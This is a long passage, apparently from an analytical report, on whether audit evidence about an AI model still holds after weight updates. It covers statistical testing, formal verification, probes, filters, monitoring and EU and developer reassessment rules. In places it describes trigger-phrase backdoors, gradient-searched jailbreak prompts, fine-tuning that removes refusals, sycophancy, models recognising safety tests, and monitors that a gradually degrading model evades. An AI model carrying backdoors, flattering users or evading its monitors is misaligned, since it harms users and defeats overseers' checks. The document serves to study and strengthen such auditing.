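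Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, show how well reusing old test results can work for image classifiers that label many noisy copies of a picture and return the most common label. If a label wins often enough, a theorem guarantees that no alteration of the picture below a certain size can change the result. After quantising or pruning the network, the researchers fed it the same noisy copies as before and measured how often its labels differed. They then subtracted an upper bound on that rate from the old winning margin. For two large networks, the bound averaged 1% or less. Reusing the old results made certifying the new network up to 4.1 times faster than starting again. The researchers also prove that the risks of error in the two estimates add up, even when both use the same random samples.

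Free text also poses a problem when a language model judges the replies. The argument depends on identical replies getting identical verdicts, and the model may not be that consistent. Balachandran therefore excludes judged free text from the theory's guarantees.

### Several updates in a row

Testers can apply the inequality again after each update, but the allowances accumulate. If each update can add up to 0.1 percentage points to the failure rate, an initial bound of 0.1% rises to 1.1% after ten updates. Medical statisticians call a similar problem bio-creep, in which quality declines over a series of approvals that each allow a small loss.

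Balachandran limits the total risk of a false certificate over an endless series of updates by giving the kth update a share of the permitted error proportional to 1/k². Real losses can still add up, even if each one stays within the tolerance. An auditor can prevent this by comparing each new version with A instead of with its immediate predecessor, as long as A is still available.

### Regression tests

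In regression testing, software engineers rerun a fixed set of tests after every change to check that nothing has broken. For AI models, the most informative form is a paired test, in which testers give both versions of the model the same prompts and examine only those where the verdict changed.

Suppose A fails on 60 of 3,000 prompts and B on 75. If the two versions had answered separate samples, the difference could easily be chance. A standard test gives a probability of about 10% that B would have at least 15 more failures if the versions were equally good. Now suppose they answered the same prompts, and B fails on 20 that A passed and passes five that A failed. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, assumes that if the update made the model neither better nor worse, each of these 25 changes was equally likely to go either way. The chance of 20 or more changes for the worse would then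 be only 0.2%.

Paired tests have little power when failures are rare. If B has repaired nothing, at least five new failures are needed to reach the usual 5% threshold. If new failures and repairs were equally likely, four changed results would all be new failures 6% of the time, and five would be 3% of the time. An update that introduces a failure on one prompt in 1,000 will produce an average of three new failures in 3,000 prompts, and will produce five or more only 18% of the time. In the other 82% of cases, the auditor would report "no significant difference" even though the failure rate had risen by 0.1 percentage points. For a safety certificate, it is better to state an upper bound on the increase.

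Such bounds can require many labelled examples. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, calculate that measuring a model's accuracy to within one percentage point, at 99.99% reliability, takes more than 46,000. If the old and new versions disagree on at most 10% of inputs, a developer can measure the difference in their accuracy just as precisely by labelling only the disagreements, which takes 2,188 labels per update.

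Balachandran's procedure also labels only the inputs on which the two versions disagree, and it can run on live traffic and stop as soon as there is enough evidence. In trials with a tolerance of one percentage point, 56% of audits of harmless updates needed no labels because the two versions agreed so often. Where the versions disagreed more, harmless updates needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labelling every input. The procedure caught 98.6% of updates that made a model worse by two points or more.

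The trials used classifiers, including language models of up to 1.4 billion weights that sorted text into categories. A tolerance of one point is ten times the auditor's bound for A. The number of labels needed grows roughly with (d/ε)², where d is the rate of disagreement and ε is the tolerance, so a tolerance of 0.1 points would require about a hundred times as many labels at the same rate of disagreement.

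Reusing a regression test also makes its results less reliable. The earlier correction for 20 candidates assumed that the vendor heard only "failed" until one of them passed. Renggli and colleagues cover a developer who gets a mixture of passes and failures and uses them to plan the next version. The tester can divide the permitted risk of error among all the possible sequences of results, of which there are at most 2ᴴ after H rounds. For 20 rounds on the auditor's 3,000 prompts, this raises the bound after a clean result from 0.1% to about 0.56%. Neither correction works if the vendor learns which prompts its model failed.

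### Reusing proofs after small weight changes

Researchers in formal verification, which proves statements about every input in a given range, have also tried to save work after an update. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) reuses the structure of an old proof. The usual proof method first calculates a rough limit on what the network can output. If the limit is too loose, the program picks one of the network's units and considers positive and negative inputs to it separately, which gives tighter limits. The program keeps splitting cases this way, forming a tree, until it has proved every case or found a counterexample.

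The proof for a slightly altered network usually needs a tree similar to the original's. Ugare and colleagues start from the old tree, remove splits that helped little, and recalculate the limits at the ends of its branches with the new weights. In their small worked example, the original proof took nine such calculations and the proof for the updated network took three. The new proof is as rigorous as one from scratch, because the program reuses only the splits it found earlier and checks every case again.

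This made verification of quantised versions 2.4 times faster on average for networks that classify small images, and 3.8 times faster for networks used in aircraft collision avoidance. The networks ranged from 300 to 9,508 units. For changes confined to the last layer, the researchers also prove how far the weights can move before the old tree might stop working. The limit is the margin by which the old proof succeeded, divided by a measure of how strongly the last layer can amplify a change.

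Later work has mostly refined the search. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes a successor by Zhang and colleagues that also uses the old tree to decide which cases to examine. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses dead ends between related questions about the same network and achieves a speed-up of up to 1.9 times. It does not carry the dead ends over to changed weights.

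In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) calculate a range for every weight before the update. The model meets its standard with any combination of weights within those ranges. The developer can then train on any data by any method, and move any weight that ends up outside its range back to the edge.

The two-weight model from the earlier section shows how this works for models with identical outputs. Suppose the model's output must stay within 10% of its input. With weights of 1 and 1, each weight can move by up to 0.048 in either direction. With weights of 10 and 0.1, the limit is about 0.0099. The earlier training step moved the weights of the balanced version by 0.01, which is within its range. It moved the small weight of the other version by 0.1, so the developer would have had to move that weight back into range. Someone with access to the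 weights can calculate these ranges before training, but black-box tests would give identical results for both models.

For larger networks, the calculated ranges are narrower than they need to be, and the problem gets worse with depth. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers of a deep network may become almost frozen, which would leave little room to learn anything new. Their experiments used small image classifiers, a pre-trained ResNet18 network, and text classifiers that used a language model's numerical summaries. The guarantees for text covered those classifiers, not the language models. All the guarantees concerned average accuracy on a task, which a program can calculate from the weights, whereas the auditor's standard for A depends on judging free text.

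## What evidence beyond outputs adds

Besides model A's replies, an auditor could study the model's internals, the vendor's documents, the effects of trial updates, the filters around the model and what happens once customers use it.

### How much access an auditor needs

Casper and colleagues argue for white-box access partly because it makes finding failures more efficient. With black-box access, an auditor looking for a harmful prompt has to try one wording after another. With the weights, a program can use gradients to estimate which changes to the prompt would most increase the probability of a bad reply. Words can't be adjusted in small steps as the pixels of an image can, so the program uses the gradients to shortlist changes and then tests them. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish that a human tester would not think to try. Attacks that researchers developed this way on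 open models have also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights the researchers did not have.

The auditor can also bypass the prompt and alter the activations directly. This makes some failures easier to find, because activations can change by tiny amounts, so gradients work well on them. Some of these failures may be false alarms, since there may be no prompt that produces those activations. Both methods are good at disproving claim 3, that no input causes failure. If they find nothing, the auditor has more reason for confidence than after a black-box search, but still has no bound.

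Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have at least black-box access because the same training data and code can produce models that behave differently, whereas a finished model's replies are direct evidence of how that model behaves. Black-box tests also protect trade secrets. An auditor can reuse the same test on the next version however the vendor built it, which is especially useful if the vendor updates its model every few weeks.

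Cen and Alur go too far when they write that black-box audit results are guaranteed to be faithful to how a system would behave in practice. The test-sorting model A* is a counterexample. They also list as an open problem how to ensure that audit evidence reflects behaviour after release.

One way to decide how much further access an auditor needs is to treat the audit as a statistical test, which starts from a presumption. If the law presumes that a model complies, the vendor gains by revealing as little as possible. Thirty replies without a failure would not overturn that presumption, although they are consistent with a failure rate of almost 10%. If the law presumes that the model does not comply, the vendor has to supply enough evidence to show that it does. The certificate for model A meets this stricter standard for a failure rate of one in a thousand.

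Much of the disagreement disappears once the auditor chooses a claim. To support claim 2, a bound on the failure rate, the auditor needs randomly sampled prompts, the model's replies and a competent judge. Reading the weights would not by itself tighten the bound. Replies are not enough to support claims 3 and 4, which cover untested inputs and later versions, and Casper and colleagues are right to ask for more.

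Documents can also show an auditor what to test. Around 2017, Facebook's news feed algorithm gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have led Facebook to reconsider. Such an audit could also have led OpenAI to reconsider the thumbs-up signal that probably made GPT-4o sycophantic.

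In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) make a stronger argument for access to a model's internals. They write that such access reveals harmful capabilities regardless of where a company deploys the model. That may be true of capabilities, but failure rates depend on the deployment. An auditor who found model A's Faroese flaw in its weights would still not know how many of a customer's messages are in Faroese.

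Vendors worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues propose that auditors either run their analyses through an interface that never releases the weights or work at the vendor's offices, as nuclear inspectors do at nuclear plants. They also report that Google claimed, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, that there would always be better ways, such as input-output testing, to check a system's performance than access to its source code. They call this claim unsubstantiated.

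### Proofs about every input

Formal verification can establish claim 3 for a stated range of inputs, provided that the verifier can write the requirement as a mathematical condition.

The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers built an experimental version that replaced a very large table of instructions with 45 small neural networks. Each network takes five numbers describing the distance, directions and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a sharp turn. In 2017, Guy Katz, who later co-designed RoMA, and his colleagues used a program called Reluplex to prove properties of these networks. One was that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. The program also found an input on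 which one network violated a different property.

Each of these networks has 300 hidden units. A unit passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Once the program fixes which units pass on their inputs, the network reduces to a linear formula, and standard methods can find its highest and lowest values. There are 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, ways to fix the 300 units, so verification is feasible only because the program can rule out most of them in large groups.

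Such programs have improved a great deal since, but they still fail on some fairly modest networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists results on networks that classify small photographs. The fastest program proved some properties in about eight seconds. It took 38.5 seconds on another property, which no other program finished, and no program reached an answer on several others. Such a proof typically covers only slight alterations of one photograph. For language, researchers are still working out how to set suitable problems, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) cites work on generating them. Nobody appears to have proved a comparable safety property for a whole chatbot with billions of weights.

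Even with much faster programs, the auditor of model A would have to state the standard mathematically. That is easy when the standard is that a network must not choose a particular one of five pieces of advice, but there is no formula for "the reply gives no useful help with making a weapon." The auditor could use the verdict of a judge model instead, but the proof would then show only that A never writes anything the judge flags, and the judge may miss some harmful replies.

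A proof covers only the weights that the program analysed, so claim 4 needs a proof that covers a range of weights as well as a range of inputs.

### Probes inside the model

A probe is a small program that reads a particular piece of information from a model's activations, for example whether the current input contains a trigger. Srivastava describes a probe's quality by

γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1

where α₁ is the share of triggers that the probe flags and α₀ is the share of other inputs that it correctly leaves alone. A perfect probe has a γ of 1, and guessing gives 0. Srivastava's white-box theorem concerns a tester who wants to estimate the average loss in use to within ε, with a probability of at most η of missing by more. It states that the following number of samples is enough:

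m ≥ (18/(γ²ε²)) × log(12/η)

For γ = 0.5, ε = 0.05 and η = 0.05, m is about 158,000. The tester needs that many inputs from real use and the same number from the test distribution.

A black-box tester with inputs from real use could simply send them to the model, judge the replies and take the average. By Hoeffding's inequality, the number needed for the same accuracy is

m ≥ log(2/η)/(2ε²)

or about 740. In this comparison, the white-box tester needs over 200 times as many inputs from real use. The white-box tester's advantage over Srivastava's black-box tester, who has no inputs from real use, therefore comes from the data and not from access to the weights.

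The theorem also has an error in its correction for the probe's mistakes. Suppose 10% of inputs in use are triggers, and the model fails on all of them and on nothing else, so the true loss is 0.1. Let the probe flag 75% of triggers and 25% of other inputs, which gives a γ of 0.5. The model then fails on 25% of flagged inputs and about 3.6% of unflagged ones. Srivastava's formulas convert these figures into a loss of 0.36 on triggers, where the true figure is 1, and −0.07 on other inputs, where it is 0. Combining them gives an average loss of about −0.03, which is impossible, and more samples would not help. The tester could get the right answer by weighting the two observed rates by the shares of flagged and unflagged inputs:

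0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.036 ≈ 0.1

But this is just the average loss over all inputs, which a black-box tester can calculate without a probe.

If the tester uses a stand-in for real use, Srivastava's error margin grows by up to τL, where τ is the total variation distance between the stand-in and real use, and L is the difference in loss between triggers and other inputs. For the Faroese bank, τ is about 0.5 for the vendor's log if the rest of the mix is the same, so the estimate could be off by 50 percentage points, and a probe would not reduce this error.

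Probes can still save work, because a program can run one on every message and send only the flagged messages to a person. They can also support claim 3 for a single kind of failure. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might adapt its answers to the user's politics. If nothing in its activations distinguished conservative users from liberal ones, its answers could not depend on the difference. This condition is hard to meet because a chatbot that can repeat what a user said about their politics must have kept that information somewhere, which is harmless in itself.

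Inferring a model's behaviour from what its activations contain is also risky. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical study by Basu and colleagues that found a 53-point gap between hazard detection in a model's activations and in its output. The model often did not act on hazard information that its activations contained. An auditor who had tested only the probe used to read the activations would have thought the model much safer than it was.

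### Identical results on the certification data

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, use a theorem to argue for looking inside models. The theorem covers certificates based only on the inputs, correct answers and model outputs in data from a certification distribution. These include accuracy and calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its success rate. It states that a reliable model and a compromised one can be identical on every such certificate and still behave very differently in use.

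The proof adds an input v that is always zero in the certification data, like a sensor that switches on only in an emergency. The reliable model f ignores v. The compromised model f′ adds it to its score s with a weight W:

s_f′(x) = s_f(x) + W × v(x)

The two models give the same outputs as long as v is zero. When v becomes 1 in use, a large W reverses some of the decisions of f′. In the researchers' simulation, the two models made identical predictions on the certification data, but their accuracy in use was 0.82 and 0.41. A second theorem shows that the results stay close if v is only nearly constant in the certification data.

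Shakhovska and colleagues tell the models apart by measuring how strongly each model's score responds to each input and comparing the pattern with a reference. Unlike f, model f′ responds to v. The researchers conclude that nobody can certify a model against this kind of failure before release if the vendor offers only black-box access.

That conclusion is too strong for a tester who can choose the inputs, because they could set v to 1 and the two models would give different outputs. The theorem restricts certificates to samples in which v is never 1. This restriction is a case of distribution shift, like testing model A on a log with no Faroese in it. When the right input is hard to find among very many, the tester could use a response map to decide where to look. However, the map doesn't show whether the response is harmful, and it requires a reference from a model the tester trusts.

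The method also can't detect the fragile models that Bakman and colleagues describe. For example, the two-weight models with weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) have identical response maps. The method can therefore help with claim 3 but not claim 4.

Shakhovska and colleagues also ran an experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model they trained to predict which Telegram messages people would forward widely. When they planted a trigger phrase in the training data, the model's results on clean data hardly changed, but the rate at which the phrase changed its predictions rose from 39% to 99%. A black-box tester who knew the phrase could have exposed the backdoor by adding the phrase to a few messages.

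### Fine-tuning as a test

An auditor can get direct evidence about the effects of weight updates by fine-tuning the model. Casper and colleagues recommend fine-tuning during audits because a small amount of training can bring back harmful abilities that a developer has tried to remove. Tlaie and Farrell recommend comparing the model's safety before and after fine-tuning. The auditor can do this without seeing the weights if the vendor offers a fine-tuning service that lets the auditor choose the data and test the result.

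The auditor's conclusions depend on how they choose the updates. Suppose they define a distribution of updates, such as LoRA training for one to five passes on datasets from a list of 500 customers' projects. They draw 30 updates at random, apply each to a fresh copy of model A, and test every copy on 3,000 prompts. If all 30 copies pass, the auditor can apply the rule from the section on clean test results, counting updates instead of prompts, and conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 9.5% of updates in that distribution make the model fail the test.

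The test can miss a bad copy, since one with a failure rate of one in a thousand still has a 5% chance of giving 3,000 acceptable replies. Allowing for this raises the bound to about 10%, so the auditor could say that at most one in ten updates of this kind pushes the failure rate past one in a thousand. To lower the bound to 1%, the auditor would need to do about 315 training runs and judge 945,000 replies.

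Safe copies can also fail the test. If every copy had a true failure rate of only one in 10,000, the chance of no failures in all 90,000 replies would be about 0.01%. A practical test would have to allow a few failures per copy and use more prompts to keep the same bound.

Test fine-tuning thus supports a weaker form of claim 4, which covers an average over the updates that the auditor sampled from. It gives sample-level assurance about updates, which can miss failures outside the sample, just as sample-level assurance about prompts can. An auditor who had fine-tuned only on school maths problems would have passed the fragile Llama that Bakman and colleagues built.

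The vendor's next update may also differ from anything on the auditor's list, for instance because it uses a new training method. Deliberate attacks need separate treatment, because an auditor can learn little about them from a random sample of customers' projects. Qi and colleagues removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards with only ten examples. If an auditor knows which update the vendor plans, the most useful approach is to apply that exact update to a copy of A and test the copy. This tests model B before its release, so the auditor no longer needs to infer anything from A.

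### Filters that stay the same

A filter is a separate program that checks messages going into or out of a model. Fine-tuning the model doesn't change the filter's weights or rules, so some of the evidence about the filter remains valid.

How much remains valid depends on the filter. If the vendor's software blocks every reply that contains a 16-digit number, to protect customers' card details, the complete system never outputs such a number, whatever the model's weights are. An auditor who has checked the blocking program can make claims 3 and 4 about this one property for as long as the program stays in place. If an agent runs on a computer without a network connection, no update to its weights will let it send an email. These guarantees cover only what a simple program can recognise or prevent, so a reply that spells out the card number in words would get through.

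Most safety filters have to assess meaning, so they are usually models themselves. A filter's output for a given text stays the same after an update to the main model, but the texts it receives can change. For example, a filter might catch 99% of bad replies in English and 20% of those in Faroese. It would catch 91% of model A's bad replies if 90% of them were in English and the rest in Faroese, but only about 60% of model B's if they were split evenly between the two languages.

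Probes are less durable than filters because they read activations, and an update can change what a given pattern of activations means. A vendor that monitors A with a probe therefore has to test the probe again on B, even if B's replies look the same.

Casper and colleagues point out that a black-box auditor can't examine a filter separately from the model behind it. If model A gave 3,000 clean replies with a filter on, the filter may have blocked some bad ones. The result then applies only to the model and filter together, so a customer who runs A without the filter can't rely on it.

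### What the NIST proof shows

In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is universally robust against adversarial prompts. NIST describes guardrails as constraints that developers build in to stop a system from producing prohibited content. If the announcement is right, no auditor can establish claim 3 for a chatbot that is capable of producing such content, whatever evidence the auditor has.

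The proof comes from *Robust AI Security and Alignment* by the NIST scientist Vassilev (2025), published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. The proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin developed in the 1970s. The main theorem concerns a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a valid proof. For every checker, there is a true statement that it will never accept, whatever proof it receives.

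The statement in the proof is "every algorithm that outputs x is longer than n", where x is a forbidden prompt and n is a large number. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose the checker accepts a proof of this statement for some forbidden prompt x.
2. Write a program that goes through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts one, and then outputs that prompt.
3. The program consists of a fixed piece of code and the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down. If n is large enough, the whole program is shorter than n.
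4. A program shorter than n has now output x, so the statement that the checker accepted is false. This is a contradiction.

The checker therefore never accepts the statement, although it is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

This result is about how far one can compress a prompt, not whether a guardrail will stop it. A filter can block x without computing the length of the shortest program that outputs x. Vassilev defines the forbidden prompts as those that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so the guardrail stops every prompt that the proof covers. The theorem applies even to the checker in a filter that blocks all prompts, although no prompt can get past that filter.

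Vassilev's theorem doesn't establish that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, although Vassilev draws that conclusion and NIST's announcement presents it as an implication of the proof. A second theorem extends the result to real models, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete table of correct verdicts would cover every prompt. Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out such a table, though it would be too large for anyone to build.

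The conclusion may still be true of every useful chatbot. A filter that blocks everything is useless, and people keep finding ways past real filters. NIST recommends that developers search constantly for new attacks, update their guardrails against them, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds, so that new attacks take more resources than attackers have. This advice is sensible, and the record of successful attacks supports it better than the theorem does. But every update to the guardrails also changes the system that the auditor tested, even if the model's weights stay the same.

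### Monitoring and approval that can lapse

Monitoring means checking a system's behaviour while people use it. If the vendor judges a random sample of each day's replies, the sample comes from the current version and the current mix of messages. Unlike an older test, it therefore supports claim 2 without assuming that customers still send the same messages or that the model is unchanged.

Sampling a deployed model's replies can reveal failures only after the replies have been sent. If model B answers a million messages a day and fails on one in 1,000, a daily sample of 3,000 replies will probably include a failure on the first day, but by then about 1,000 users may have received a bad reply. If the failure rate is one in a million, the daily samples would probably include no failures for months.

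A vendor can also monitor inputs without judging the replies. Shakhovska and colleagues tested such a monitor on text classifiers. When a system used it to decide when to withhold an answer, errors fell by 28%. With this kind of monitor, the vendor of model A could find out, before anyone had judged a reply, that a customer had started sending Faroese messages. The monitor would not detect a new fault in model B if the messages stayed the same.

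Konrad and colleagues base a general argument about approval on this kind of evidence. They call it a fallacy to treat understanding a model's internals as the decisive condition for using it. Patients rely on a surgeon without a theory of the surgeon's brain because there are examinations, supervised practice, records of results, legal liability and the power to withdraw a licence. They argue that AI systems need similar arrangements. Approval should cover one use instead of the model in general, rest on checks that outsiders can repeat, and continue only under monitoring. Someone must be accountable, the people affected must be able to appeal, and the authority must be able to revoke the approval. If any of these six elements is missing, the authority should withhold approval, however good the others are.

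One reason to limit approval to a particular use is that AI ability is uneven. In a field experiment that Konrad and colleagues cite, consultants with AI did better on many tasks, but on one complex task beyond the system's abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer than consultants without it. For model A, approval for the use in the vendor's log would not have covered its use at the bank in the Faroe Islands, which would have needed a separate test.

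The proposal replaces a promise about later versions with a duty to monitor them and a power to stop them. It doesn't make claim 4 true. This approach is reasonable if failures are visible, frequent enough to count and correctable, but it depends on monitoring that often doesn't exist, even in medicine. Konrad and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of documents for AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration contained a prospective study of the device after its release. Revocation also can't prevent the harm from a failure that is serious the first time it happens.

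## When laws, contracts and developers' policies require a new assessment

An authority that can withdraw an approval has to decide which changes to a model make the old evidence too weak to rely on. Some rules require a new assessment after every change. Others base the requirement on the computing power used for the change or its estimated effect on risk, exempt changes that a regulator approved beforehand, or set a date for the next assessment. A contract can also leave the decision to the buyer and only require the vendor to announce its changes.

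### Any change to the weights

European law on measuring instruments comes close to requiring a new assessment after every change. It covers devices such as taximeters, whose readings determine what people pay. Each instrument must identify its software and keep evidence of any intervention in it, and the official guidance relies on hashes for this. Esche, Ho and colleagues (2025) point out in *Practical security of evidence for regulated artificial intelligence modules* that if an AI module keeps learning after its sale, every change to its weights produces a new hash and would require a new conformity assessment.

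In 2023, the International Organization of Legal Metrology's document D 31 offered a way to keep a measuring instrument in use when its network's weights change. The manufacturer records a hash of the weights after each change and stores the weights outside the instrument. If somebody disputes a measurement, an inspector can retrieve the exact version that made it and check whether it works within the legal limits. This preserves the evidence but postpones the assessment, possibly until after a dispute. It also requires access to the weights, and the archive grows with every update and, if each instrument learns separately, with the number of instruments.

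Esche and colleagues, most of whom work at Germany's national metrology institute, tried to replace the archive with a black-box monitor. They tested it on the kind of network that a speed camera uses to tell cars, trucks, buses and motorcycles apart, since different vehicles can have different speed limits. It works as follows:

1. During an initial period in which the camera's network does not change, train a second network to predict its answers.
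2. Afterwards, compare the two networks' answers to each new image, and calculate how often they agree over a sliding window.
3. If agreement falls more than 3% below its starting level, send a warning to everyone concerned.
4. Otherwise, keep training the monitor on the camera's latest answers.

The monitor issued no warning when the researchers retrained the camera's network four times, adding 1,000 images each time, or when they replaced the network with a larger one that did the same job. When they substituted a network trained to recognise birds and horses, agreement dropped below 40% and the monitor issued a warning.

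Esche and colleagues wanted a monitor that would not react to minor repairs, so its failure to flag the retraining is partly a success. But the fourth step lets the monitor adapt to a network that slowly gets worse, and the researchers acknowledge that it would miss a gradual replacement. The monitor also compares the camera's behavior with its past behavior, so a camera that had always mistaken buses for trucks could score perfectly. Even a sudden drop in agreement of two percentage points would pass, which is 20 times the failure rate that the auditor's certificate allows for model A. The researchers consider using a general-purpose model as the monitor infeasible for now.

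A full assessment after every change would be very expensive for a chatbot vendor that updates its weights every week. It would also mean requiring the same assessment for rounding the weights as for completely retraining the model. Most rules for AI are therefore meant to distinguish large changes from small ones.

### One third of the original compute

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks. Many companies fine-tune a general-purpose model that another developer trained. Under the European Commission's guidelines, they become providers themselves only if the modification uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original. The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, but they are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

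Developers often keep their training compute secret. If a modifier can't be expected to know the figure, the guidelines use one third of a general threshold instead. That threshold is 10²³ arithmetic operations for ordinary general-purpose models and 10²⁵ for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks specific to the most advanced models.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals with far less than a third of the original compute. Meta trained Llama-3.2-3B on up to nine trillion tokens. The compute for training a given model is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so a company would have to fine-tune Llama-3.2-3B on about three trillion to cross the threshold. Seth and colleagues weakened its refusals with 8,000 medical conversations. Even at 1,000 tokens per conversation, one pass through them would take eight million tokens, less than one 300,000th of the threshold.

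The threshold is therefore nearly useless for predicting whether behaviour has changed. Compute measures how much work went into an update, but the update's effect also depends on what the examples teach and, as in the two-weight model, how sensitive the weights are to them.

The Commission chose the number for a different purpose, which was to spare most people who adapt a model the duties of a provider. It describes those who do take on these duties as exceptions. A small company that trains a chatbot on its own customer messages would otherwise have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, write a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Even a company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own modification, including the new data.

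None of those duties involves safety testing, so lowering the threshold for ordinary general-purpose models would produce a lot of paperwork and few, if any, new measurements of how the modified models behave. Providers of models with systemic risk, however, must evaluate them and try to make them fail. The high threshold has a real drawback for these models, because a company can fine-tune one of the most capable models on the market, weaken its refusals, and remain far below the level at which it would have to run such an evaluation.

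The threshold seems to me a defensible way to allocate legal duties, as long as nobody takes it to mean that smaller changes are safe. A customer who hears that an update fell below the threshold knows who must keep the documents, but still needs a test of the updated model to learn whether it refuses dangerous requests. A regulator could ask those who make smaller changes for a short test without making them providers.

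The one-third rule applies to other companies' modifications. If the original provider keeps training its own model, the guidelines treat everything after the first large training run as part of one lifecycle, whether it happens before or after release. If the vendor of model A trained it from scratch and then fine-tuned it into B, the two would legally be the same model, even though they are different functions. The vendor would have to keep its documentation up to date throughout that lifecycle.

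These duties have applied to newly released models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duties began.

### Compute and the calendar in developers' policies

AI companies have also used compute thresholds to decide when to retest their own models for dangerous abilities. They usually measured "effective compute", which adjusts the amount of computing for improvements in training methods. If a new method gets the same result with half the computing power, using it counts as doubling the compute.

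Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, set the goal of evaluating models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required a comprehensive assessment once a model had reached four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Anthropic said it used calendar time because it had no better way to measure the effect of those improvements.

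The two triggers cover different changes. After a fourfold increase in effective compute, a model may have learned to do something new, such as planning a cyberattack. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities with very little compute, so a policy based on compute alone would miss them. A deadline for reassessment eventually catches these small updates, along with changes in how people use or attack the model.

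A rule that requires an assessment every six months limits how old the evidence can become, but it doesn't ensure that the evidence describes the version in service. A vendor that updates its model every week could release about 25 versions between deadlines, and the assessment would cover only the last. If the 10th version became unsafe and the 15th fixed the problem, the assessment would miss it.

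OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set no fixed multiple. It covered new frontier models, and smaller updates if they brought an unexpectedly large increase in capability. It also covered deployment changes significant enough that the earlier reports no longer reasonably applied. This is more flexible, but someone has to notice the unexpected increase before the rule takes effect.

All of these triggers are based on a model's capabilities. The problem with OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update was a change in the model's behavioral tendencies, so a retest triggered by capability would have tested the wrong property.

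Companies also revise these policies often. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, introduced risk reports every three to six months. Because the company writes the policy, it can change what triggers a new assessment as well as decide whether an update has met that condition. To find out whether an update required a new assessment, an outsider has to check which version of the policy was in force at the time.

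### The effect on risk

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* focuses on the assessment rather than the update. It is part of a voluntary code of practice that providers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The experts who led its drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have models with systemic risk.

Before releasing such a model, a signatory writes a report that justifies why the risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification "has been materially undermined". The chapter gives examples of such grounds:

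- One of the conditions that the provider itself listed as undermining the justification has come about.
- The model's capabilities or propensities have changed materially, for example through further training, new tools or more computing power for each reply.
- People use the model differently, or companies have built it into other systems.
- The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
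- New findings suggest that the earlier tests were a poor guide to behaviour outside the test.

Only the second example requires any change to the model, and it includes changes that leave the weights alone. The third could apply if a bank in the Faroe Islands started to use model A. The last could apply if researchers discovered that a model had recognised its safety tests, even if the provider had changed nothing since release. A rule based on hashes or compute would not require a new assessment in either of these last two cases.

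If the provider deliberately changes a model in a way that triggers an update to the report, it must finish a full risk assessment before making the changed model available. For other triggers, such as an incident, the chapter allows a reasonable amount of time. The provider may reuse any parts of its earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

Even without one of these triggers, providers must send the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and access to tools haven't changed since the last report, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as at least as safe as a suitable earlier model for every risk identified.

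The word "materially" is hard to apply because a provider that fine-tunes A into B has to test B to judge whether its propensities have changed enough to undermine the old justification. The chapter partly solves this with lighter evaluations, which can be automatic, at trigger points that the provider chooses and justifies in advance. The provider can define these points by time, compute, stage of development or access to users, among other things. Worrying results lead to a broader assessment or a full one.

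This works only if the light test is sensitive enough to detect new failures. If B introduces a new failure on one prompt in 1,000 and the provider tests it with 300 random prompts, there is a 74% chance that none of them reveals the failure. The provider could then honestly conclude that it has no reasonable grounds to believe anything has changed, and skip the full assessment that might have found the problem. A smaller light test is less likely to reveal such grounds, so the AI Office would need to examine how sensitive the tests are as well as their results.

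### Substantial modification of high-risk systems

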